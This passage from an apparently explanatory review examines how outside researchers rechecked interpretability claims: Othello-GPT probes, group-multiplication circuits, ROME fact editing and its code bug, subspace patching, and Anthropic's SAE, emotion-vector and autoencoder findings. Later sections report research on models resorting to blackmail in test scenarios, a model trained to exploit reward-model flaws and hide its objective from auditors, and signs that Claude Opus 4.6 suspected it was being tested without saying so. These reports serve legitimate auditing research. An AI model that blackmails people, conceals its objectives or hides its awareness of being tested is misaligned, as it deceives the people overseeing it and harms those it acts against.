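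It is also unclear which transcoders were used to find the Texas step. Hanna and colleagues write that they used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, or nearly 100,000 per layer, but the graph their paper links to seems to come from Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. All the feature numbers saved in the link are below 16,384, the number of features in each of those transcoders, and one of them, 5943 in layer 21, matches a Gemma Scope feature for cities that Lin describes elsewhere. A Texas step would be more convincing in a cross-layer graph, because the training penalty there works against it. Anyone can settle this by tracing the prompt with both, since the model, the code and both sets of transcoders are public.

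These graphs also leave out part of the mechanism. The model uses attention to move information about the state from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Because circuit tracing freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show that the information moved but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Anthropic published an extension for attention in 2025, but by August nobody had reproduced it on open models.

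OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, released a similar extension for Qwen3-1.7B, which Lin and colleagues added to Neuronpedia in April 2026. It replaces both attention and the feed-forward layers with sparse features, and each attention feature comes with a list of the features that made it attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia's example is the Dallas prompt, so outsiders can now examine the step that the earlier graphs left out. The announcement shows the graph but no intervention results, so the new part of the explanation remains a hypothesis until someone changes those attention features and checks the answer.

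## Which claims changed after others reanalysed released models?

Outsiders mostly had to try circuit tracing on models other than Anthropic's, but when researchers release the network their claim is about, others can study the same weights. The best-known example is a network that learned a board game.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. The model received only lists of moves such as "E3", without the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, the error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain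 the performance.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a non-linear probe has an extra hidden layer. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights (about 27%). Non-linear probes reduced the error to as little as 1.7%. The paper concluded that if the model represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form". This result mattered beyond Othello because SAEs and steering both assume that models represent concepts as directions.

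Li and colleagues released their code and model weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used those weights but changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their probes had to tell the current player's discs ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). These are the lowest error rates that each study found in any layer:

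| Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

The two studies differ by a few points on the probes they share, but labelling discs "mine" and "yours" makes a much bigger difference. Let $m = +1$ for a disc that belongs to the current player ("mine") and $-1$ for an opponent's disc ("yours"), and let $s = +1$ when black is the current player and $-1$ when white is. A disc is black exactly when $s \times m = +1$. If the model stores $s$ and $m$ linearly, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't read disc colour because no weighted sum of $s$ and $m$ gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it can recover the colour.

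Probing shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted the activations until their non-linear probe reported a changed board, then checked whether the model predicted legal moves for that board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one vector per layer in the "mine" or "yours" direction. On 1,000 test positions, the model's legal-move predictions had an average of 0.10 errors after this simpler edit and 0.12 after Li and colleagues' edit, compared with 2.72 with no edit.

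Most of the original claim therefore survived. The model does track the board and does use it to choose moves, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the earlier paper without contradicting it. Only the conclusion about the form of the representation fell, and it fell because the first team had assumed the wrong concept. (Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, so this wasn't a dispute between rival groups.)

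The reanalysis also found that, from about move 30, the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which neither account explains. It may have a shortcut for the end of the game. Editing the board representation at that stage still changed the model's predictions, which suggests that it uses the shortcut and the board representation together. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer Othello model also had a linear board representation but didn't use it to choose moves, while a four-layer model with a single attention head per layer did use it. An accurate linear probe is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on what the probe reads.

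### Two explanations of the same calculation

Lan and colleagues argue for better auditing using two papers that contradict each other. Those papers also studied a small network on an artificial task. The network receives two shuffles of five cards, each from 120 possibilities, and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does this with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle $g$ as a matrix $\rho(g)$, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. The network would look up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and score every possible answer $c$ with

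$$\text{score}(c) = \text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

Here tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because the three shuffles then cancel out.

Scores of this form, using only two of the available representations, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Ablating the product matrix of the main representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. But the product accounted for only about 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, and the paper didn't explain in detail how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

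*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same architecture and training set-up but reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron indicates whether the combined shuffle has a simple property, such as moving card 1 to position 5. The neuron adds one number from each input shuffle, and the sum is zero exactly when the combined shuffle has the property. With 25 such properties, one for each card and position, the network can identify the shuffle. Mathematicians call the sets of shuffles that share such a property cosets.

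Stander and colleagues found that in 228 newly trained networks, over 99% of neurons gave more uniform values within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles. When they replaced the neurons' activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with the absolute value, the loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. This drop makes sense if a neuron only has to signal whether its sum is zero, but it would not be expected from the matrix account. They found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, apart from the trivial case in which the "matrix" is a single number, and argued that most of Chughtai's other evidence fits cosets equally well.

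The two teams shared a task, a network design and public code, but not trained weights. The different weights don't seem to explain their disagreement, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both teams' patterns in every network they examined. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and its weights are also roughly constant on cosets. The papers were hard to compare because each used its own measure to describe individual neurons, then inferred a whole algorithm from those descriptions, even though many algorithms fit either pattern.

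Wu and colleagues looked at how the neurons fit together. For the main representation, each shuffle rearranges five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the network has a neuron for each pair of points. This also explains a puzzle in Chughtai's results, where the networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons for the first and $10^2 = 100$ for the second.

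They then set a demanding test, in which an explanation must yield a proof that the network answers at least a certain percentage of inputs correctly. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the highest other logit. It also calculates the most that the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the difference can change that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right on that input.

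| Basis for the proof, 100 networks | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checking every input without an explanation | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation, all networks | 50.4% |
| The same, for the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% |

An explanation should make a proof faster than checking every input, and the new one did (0.75 seconds against 2.20). The 0% bound for cosets is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks, because Wu and colleagues warn that a poor bound can come from pessimistic assumptions made in turning an informal explanation into a proof. The bound does show that the published account left a lot unspecified, although Stander and colleagues claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the networks. Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could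 not hold, and the results pointed the same way. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them could have refuted it.

Both teams' observations about neurons held up, but neither team's algorithm did in full. The algorithm proposed to replace them is also incomplete, since it covers only about half of the networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, in a simplified network that squares its neurons' inputs, training almost always drives each neuron towards a single representation (together with its mirror image, in some cases). This supports Chughtai and colleagues' basic observation and partly explains it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset idea to clock-style arithmetic by allowing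 approximate cosets.

### Where a model stores a fact

Researchers have no known algorithm to compare an explanation of a language model with, so they often test a claim about where something happens by changing the model there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) did this for facts. The peak in this influential study's results nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda swapped words instead of adding noise.

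Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise added to the subject's name, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, the feed-forward layers had a larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). They took this as evidence that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts.

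They then built ROME, which edits a fact by changing the weights $W$ of one such layer:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The key $k$ represents the subject and the value $v$ the new answer. $C$ summarises the layer's usual inputs and is included to limit damage to other facts. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the layer returns the new answer for that subject. The edits worked well, and many readers took this as support for the claim about location.

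Meng and colleagues released their code and CounterFact, a dataset of facts with false replacements. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used the dataset and ROME to compare tracing with editing one fact at a time, for 652 facts that the open model GPT-J knows. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, where GPT-J is usually edited, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

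Edits succeed at almost every layer, so there is little variation between facts for tracing to predict. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other definitions of success, another dataset, other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing a fact. In the most favourable case, a task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing result explained about 3% more of the variance.

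Reanalysis overturned the link between the tracing results and ROME's ability to edit facts, but neither of those two findings. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while a successful edit shows where a change can override it, and the two places may differ. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, so the finding contradicts them less than it first seems. But edits also worked well outside the middle layers, and a successful edit can't confirm where a fact is stored if edits at nearly every other location succeed as well.

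### A bug in the editing code

ROME had another problem, which nobody could have found from the paper. Some single edits wrecked the whole model, leaving it to repeat one word. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first searched the mathematics for a cause and found none. They then read the code. The paper defines $k$ as an average over prompts that begin with random text. The code used this average in some places and the key for the bare prompt, $k_o$, in others:

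$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk_o)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k_o}$$

Multiplying this $W'$ by $k_o$ still gives exactly $v$, so the edit passes a test on the bare prompt. The denominator is always positive in the published formula, but here it can come close to zero when the two keys differ a lot. Dividing by it would then produce a very large change to the weights, which is probably why the faulty updates were orders of magnitude larger than the corrected ones.

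With consistent keys, the overall score for 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J rose from 57.53 to 80.20 out of 100. For 5,000 separate edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, it rose from 89.32 to 92.22, and on GPT-2 XL the correction made no real difference. The original results for single edits therefore stand, and the collapses came mostly from a mismatch between the code and the paper. Gupta and colleagues add that a model still degrades gradually after many edits.

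Another group doubts that the correction fully solves the problem. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), a version with consistent averaged keys kept the model stable but often failed to insert the new fact in the cases that used to cause a collapse. The equation suggests this happens because the corrected edit guarantees the new answer for the averaged key, and in those cases the bare prompt's key is far from the average. Adding random text before the prompt at test time raised the success rate on the edited prompt to 100%, but on rephrased prompts it was only 17% for GPT-2 XL and 33% for GPT-J. Average scores over thousands of edits can hide a small group of failures like this.

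### When patching a direction misleads

Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit at one place in a model doesn't prove that the model normally uses that place. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) makes a similar argument about patching only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. Such a patch can change the model's output as if it had changed a feature, even though it worked by switching on a dormant pathway that ordinary inputs don't use.

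A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $(p, q)$. The number $p$ is +1 for prompts about Italy and −1 for prompts about France, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $q$, and a value of 1 makes the model answer "Rome", but $q$ is 0 on every ordinary prompt, where the model normally finds the capital by some other route. The activation is then $(1, 0)$ for Italy and $(-1, 0)$ for France.

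Suppose a researcher patches the component along the diagonal direction, $(1, 1)$, from the Italy prompt into the France prompt. The two activations differ by $(2, 0)$, whose component along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$. Adding this to the France activation gives $(0, 1)$. The model answers "Rome", and the researcher reports that this direction represents the country. But the first coordinate has no effect on the output, and the second never varies on ordinary prompts.

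In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of the card-shuffling study) objected that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because good explanations can also qualify. The toy example shows this if $q$ also tracks the country. The activations are then $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and patching the diagonal turns the France activation into exactly the Italy one. Half of the direction still has no effect on the output, but the patch works through a number that the model uses.

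Both arguments hold. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction may not carry the feature in normal use even if patching it changes the output, though they don't conclude that the technique is unfit for interpretability. The reply shows that an inactive component isn't enough reason to dismiss the direction. Someone with the weights can separate the two cases by patching only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the toy example, patching $q$ alone has no effect in the misleading case and the full effect in the sound one. Real models are more complicated, but a researcher who reports a direction found by patching should at least try this test.

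### A negative result on GPT-2 Small

Reanalysis can also show that a method works less well than its users hoped. One small team wanted to explain ordinary GPT-2 Small predictions completely with SAE features. They reimplemented a published algorithm that estimates each feature's contribution to the loss $L$ by multiplying its activation $f$ by the gradient $\partial L / \partial f$, and links the most important features into a circuit.

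For each of five prompts, they looked at the feature the algorithm ranked as the most important immediate cause of the prediction. Only two of the five features clearly promoted the model's actual prediction: a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Even in those two cases, most features earlier in the circuit had no clear meaning. The team concluded that SAEs trained separately on each layer can't be combined into a full explanation, and suspected that cross-layer transcoders would do better.

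The team judged five prompts by eye, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Some of the circuits did contain sensible features, and ablating a clearly interpretable feature often had the expected effect. The suggested remedy also looks less certain now, given the evidence that cross-layer transcoders can skip a model's intermediate steps. But the result is a useful warning that a circuit diagram can contain relevant features without showing how they produce the output.

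### Which release was decisive

| Case | Decisive artifact | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Final weights | A new probe on the same network, so the new labels had to explain the result |
| Card shuffles | Training set-up and code | Hundreds of fresh networks, cheap enough for each team to train its own |
| Location of facts | Public models and the CounterFact dataset | A comparison of tracing and editing for each fact |
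| ROME's collapses | Editing code | A line-by-line check against the published equation |
| Subspace patching | Weights, for any real model | A test of whether later layers read the patched direction |
| GPT-2 Small circuits | Weights and SAEs | An attempt to explain individual predictions |

The card-shuffling case is the only one in which nobody needed the original weights. Retraining a one-layer network takes little computing power, and all the networks shared the same patterns. Neither is likely to be true of a large language model. In the ROME case, a faithful reimplementation from the paper would have avoided the bug in the released code without revealing it.

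We can't infer from these cases how often interpretability claims are wrong, because researchers choose prominent or suspicious results to recheck, and confirmations attract less attention. For example, after one researcher posted an SAE analysis of an Othello model, a member of another team commented that they had found very similar results and no longer saw any need to write them up.

Release itself creates a stronger selection effect. Outsiders could correct these claims, rescore the indirect-object circuit and compare SAEs with random baselines only because they had the models or could train their own with little compute. A list of revised findings will therefore come almost entirely from work on open models, and the shortage of corrections to work on closed models is not evidence that this work is more reliable.

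## What stays unchecked when a model is private?

The people who corrected the claims about Othello-GPT and ROME could run the models themselves. Some of the field's best-known findings are about Claude and GPT-4, whose internals only Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, can inspect. Outsiders can examine the examples the developer published, or repeat the study on an open model and infer what the result implies about the original.

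### What Anthropic and OpenAI released

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were using at the time. Anthropic published the paper and a website with example texts for the features. For about a day in May 2024, it also ran a demo in which anyone could talk to Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic didn't release the weights or the dictionaries. For safety and competitive reasons, it also withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots.

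Even the sizes of the dictionaries need interpreting. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features. A dead feature could be useless, or it could track something so rare that it didn't come up in 10 million tokens. Someone with the dictionary could find out by running more text through it.

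OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 is private, so nobody outside the company can test it the way Delisle and Tan tested the public GPT-2 dictionaries.

### What readers questioned from the examples

Templeton and colleagues published enough plots and examples for readers to dispute some of their interpretations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, argues that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the feature's strongest activations, which the post estimates by eye at less than 10% of the total. According to the post, Anthropic's own grading rated the typical text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge.

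If a "code error" feature is also weakly active on a lot of correct code, that hardly matters for steering, which sets the feature far above its normal range. It matters more for monitoring. A developer who stops the model whenever the feature is active will get constant false alarms, and a higher threshold will miss some real errors.

A commenter replied that activation strength should count, because removing weak activations changes a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. On this view, the label might cover most of what the feature does even if it covers few of the places where the feature is active. Settling this would require knowing how many activations occur at each strength and how removing them changes the predictions. Anthropic's website shows samples at evenly spaced strengths, but not the share of activations each sample represents.

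The post also compares the safety-related features that Anthropic listed for its smallest and largest dictionaries. Only 7 of the 22 features listed for the smallest have a counterpart on the list for the largest. If the largest dictionary lacks the other 15, whether an SAE finds a dangerous concept may depend partly on luck. But the lists may be incomplete. One commenter was 80% confident that the largest dictionary contains at least some of the missing features, and said nobody could check without Anthropic's help.

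Another objection needs only arithmetic. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which they took to mean that no neuron matches the feature strongly. The post points out that 0.3 is far above chance. Among 240,000 neurons that produced pure noise, the best match over 100,000 tokens would be below 0.02. Both sides can be right, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the variance, so a neuron can be clearly related to a feature and still be a poor substitute for it.

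### What a test on another model can show

When outsiders try to replicate a private model's result on an open model, they usually change the model, the dictionary and the code at once, and often the data too. If the replication fails, any of these changes could be the cause. A success is also ambiguous, because the open model could have a property that the private one lacks.

Let $C$ mean that the claim is true of the private model and $S$ that the replication succeeds. The odds in favour of the claim after a success are

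$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a claim about Claude has a 50% chance of being true, and a replication on an open model would succeed 70% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. A success multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, raising the probability to 64%. A failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, lowering it to 33%. If an outsider could instead test Claude itself with the original materials, and that test gave the right answer 95% of the time, the probability would move to 95% or 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between the two tests is typical.

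If a finding about a private model fails to replicate on open models, the failure counts directly against a broader claim, such as "large language models represent emotions this way". Replications on open models are therefore a good test of whether the finding is general, but they provide little evidence about whether the developer was right about its own model.

### Anthropic's dictionary results on Llama

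Ronge and colleagues, who found the "coffee" feature that was active on "coffin", ran into this problem throughout their study of Llama 3.1 8B. They found five features in layer 18 whose labels mention coffee, and chose ten words to suit each label, such as "coffeehouse playlist" for the one about café culture. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own words, but only two were.

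Some features were active on almost every token, including one labelled as being about climate change, which was active on 96.67% of them. Ronge and colleagues note that the Claude paper reports dead features but doesn't mention features like this, so readers can't tell whether Claude's dictionaries had none or whether nobody looked. Steering was also unpredictable. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the sport Llama named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and it took a larger increase to get tennis.

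These results are a good reason to distrust the labels in Llama's dictionaries, but they are weaker evidence about Claude's, the largest of which has about 1,000 times as many features as each of the Llama ones. A larger dictionary might separate "coffee" from "coffin" where a small one lumps them together, or it might also confuse them.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most widely replicated claim about a private model. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence its behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail in tests. The paper doesn't claim that Claude feels anything.

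They had Claude write 12 short stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in total, without naming the emotion. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story. The vector for emotion $e$ is its average minus the average over all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171}\bar{a}_j$$

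They then removed the directions that explained half the variance in emotionally neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion. The direction along which the 171 vectors differed most correlated with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81. The next correlated with ratings of arousal (how intense it is) at 0.66.

Anthropic published the prompts and the lists of emotions and topics, but not the code, the stories or the neutral text. Within weeks, others were repeating parts of the study. Lin and colleagues announced a draft replication on Neuronpedia that covers six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

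Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, came closest to changing only the model. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from Anthropic's prompt, then ran them through Gemma 2 27B. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used two smaller models and had each of them write a set of stories, with nine per emotion. They then tested both models on both sets:

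| Model tested | Model that wrote the stories | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result looks general because it appears in every row. Van der Ben and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, though, which inflates their figures a little. The arousal result depends heavily on the stories. Apertus-8B's figure rose from 0.17 to 0.45 when only the stories changed, so a low figure in an open model is weak evidence about whether Claude's 0.66 is right.

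Hollowell's arousal correlation almost equals the original, but Hollowell doesn't count it as a replication because it held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions. In random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation was 0.43. The gap in valence correlation, 0.72 for Gemma against 0.81 for Claude, doesn't show that the models differ, because the human ratings cover only 45 of the emotions and Claude's figure is within the range of chance variation around Gemma's. Even a larger gap could have come from the new stories or from steps that Anthropic didn't specify.

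The choice of layer could also have made a replication wrongly appear to fail. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. In Gemma 4 E4B, with the stories by Apertus, the valence correlation peaked in the first half of the model, fell to almost zero, and recovered to only about 0.2 in the final layers. Someone who copied Anthropic's layer choice could easily have concluded that this model has no valence direction. Hollowell cites similar problems in Jeong (2026), *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, where differences in implementation could reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 to 0.03.

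### Could the vectors just reflect vocabulary?

Stories about grief tend to share words even if no story contains the word "grief". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much shared words could account for by replacing the language model with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears with. Averaging the vectors of a story's words discards their order.

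For 12 emotions, this method scored a story about the right emotion higher than a story about another emotion 84–88% of the time. An outsider could therefore get vectors that separate emotions even if the model had no deep representation of emotion. But Barenholtz had to use 709 stories that another replicator generated with a small Qwen model, because Anthropic's stories are private. For the other three published claims in the same study, about places, dates and pain, Barenholtz could use the original texts. The emotion test applies to Anthropic's method but doesn't show how much of the signal in Claude comes from vocabulary.

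Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They varied only the dose in a prompt about taking Tylenol for back pain, and Claude's emotion activations changed as the dose became dangerous. They also changed Claude's behaviour by adding the vectors, a result that Barenholtz's method can't address.

### A steering result with the opposite sign

To test whether the emotion vectors influence Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and turned the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities and measured how much their scores changed. The "blissful" vector raised them by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well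 the emotion's activation had predicted the choices beforehand.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated this on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's emotion vectors predicted its choices about as well as Claude's did (−0.71 for "hostile", compared with −0.74), but steering worked backwards:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama, first run | Llama, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 171 | 30 | 171 |
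| Stories | 205,200 | 1,500 | 205,200 |
| Correlation between prediction and steering effect | 0.85 | 0.868 | −0.962 |
| Emotions that moved scores the expected way | Not stated | 10 of 10 | 3 of 35 |

Hong suggests that, because of Llama's safety training, positive emotions make the model reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average score falls. But *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong's blog post on the project, shows that a smaller run on the same model had given the expected sign, so something that changed between the two runs must also have mattered.

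Hong lists six details missing from Anthropic's paper, including how to calculate the Elo scores and exactly which layers to steer. Hong steered one layer, while Anthropic's description suggests several. The effects were also much smaller in Llama, where "content" lowered scores by 4.6 points, about 1/46 of the change from "blissful" in Claude. Llama's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower, which explains only part of that gap.

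The checking code also had bugs. At first, only 9 of the 171 vectors appeared to promote the word for their own emotion. The code had been looking for "excited" without the space that usually comes before a word, and correcting this raised the count to 57. A second check went from failing completely to passing when Hong replaced an outdated list of emotions. Uncorrected, both bugs would have looked like differences between Claude and Llama. Another error seems to remain, since one plot shows cosine similarities as high as 2.0, and a cosine can't exceed 1. Comparisons of scale between the two models are therefore unreliable.

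*Gemotions* tested blackmail, the finding with the clearest safety implications, on Gemma 4 31B, using Anthropic's scenario with 100 trials per condition. Gemma used blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with the "desperate" vector added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. This order fits Anthropic's result, but the project reports no significance test. Even the largest gap, 9 points, is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The vectors themselves matched Anthropic's findings better. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which describes the same project, reports that valence explained 32–39% of the variance in every layer tested. The second direction separated hostile emotions from peaceful ones and didn't match arousal cleanly.

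None of these replications can confirm that emotion vectors change how often Claude resorts to blackmail, though several support the more general finding that language models organise emotions by valence.

### Claims about introspection

Claims about introspection are also hard to check from outside. Jack Lindsey has found that models can sometimes report a concept after researchers add its direction to their activations. Outside researchers can ask Claude what it is thinking about, but they can't add the direction and see whether the answer changes. Without that step, an accurate report could be a good guess from the conversation. The Second Look replication on Qwen3 tested whether a model can control its activations, not whether it can report on them, so it doesn't settle this.

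### An audit model that outsiders can use

Anthropic has also rebuilt a private experiment on an open model. In the original 2025 experiment, it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find that objective. The model exploited flaws in the system that scored responses during training, for example by adding film recommendations where they didn't belong, and hid that it was doing so. Outsiders couldn't try their own methods on the model.

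In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the auditing game's model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They taught it about flaws in reward models using the same synthetic documents as in the original. In the later stages, they replaced the original's reinforcement learning, which needs complicated infrastructure, with training on pairs of better and worse responses. They also trained the model to resist questions about its objective.

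The objective was harder to detect in the rebuilt model. One technique has the model write the user's next message, and another has it continue a third-person description of "the assistant". These revealed information about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively, but both rates were close to zero in the rebuilt model.

The original figures may still be right, since the rebuilt model had a different base and different training and may have learned to hide its objective better. The techniques worked on the rebuilt model before it was trained to hide its objective, so they aren't useless. Their success seems to depend on how the model learned to conceal it, which nobody could have found out from the original model alone.

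The rebuild lets outsiders test methods on a model whose hidden objective they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature in an existing Llama SAE that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but it was also active on chemistry and other technical text. They don't know whether the feature would have helped a team unaware of the objective, but other researchers can now test this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with hidden behaviours.

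### A public method with private findings

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) show how a developer can release a method while outsiders remain unable to replicate the main findings. An NLA has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance.

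Anthropic released the training code and trained NLAs for popular open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a version that people can try. NLA descriptions sometimes include false details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. Anyone can collect thousands of descriptions from an open model and count such errors, but for Claude, outsiders can read only the examples that Anthropic chose to publish.

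The most consequential findings come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which NLAs suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify this directly, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs. Instead, they checked that the NLAs' descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in conversations with real users, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. Outsiders can run similar checks on open models but not on Claude, because they don't have its activations or the user conversations.

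In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because the training data can be checked without the NLA. But the data is private too, so outsiders can't see how common the faulty examples were or test whether removing them fixes the problem.

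## Can a private model be tested without publishing its weights?

Anthropic could let outside researchers test the Golden Gate Bridge feature without giving them Claude 3 Sonnet's weights. It could run their experiments on its own servers, invite the researchers to work in its offices, or publish the activations for a few thousand texts. A laboratory's reasons for keeping a model private will determine which of these it accepts.

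### Why laboratories withhold models

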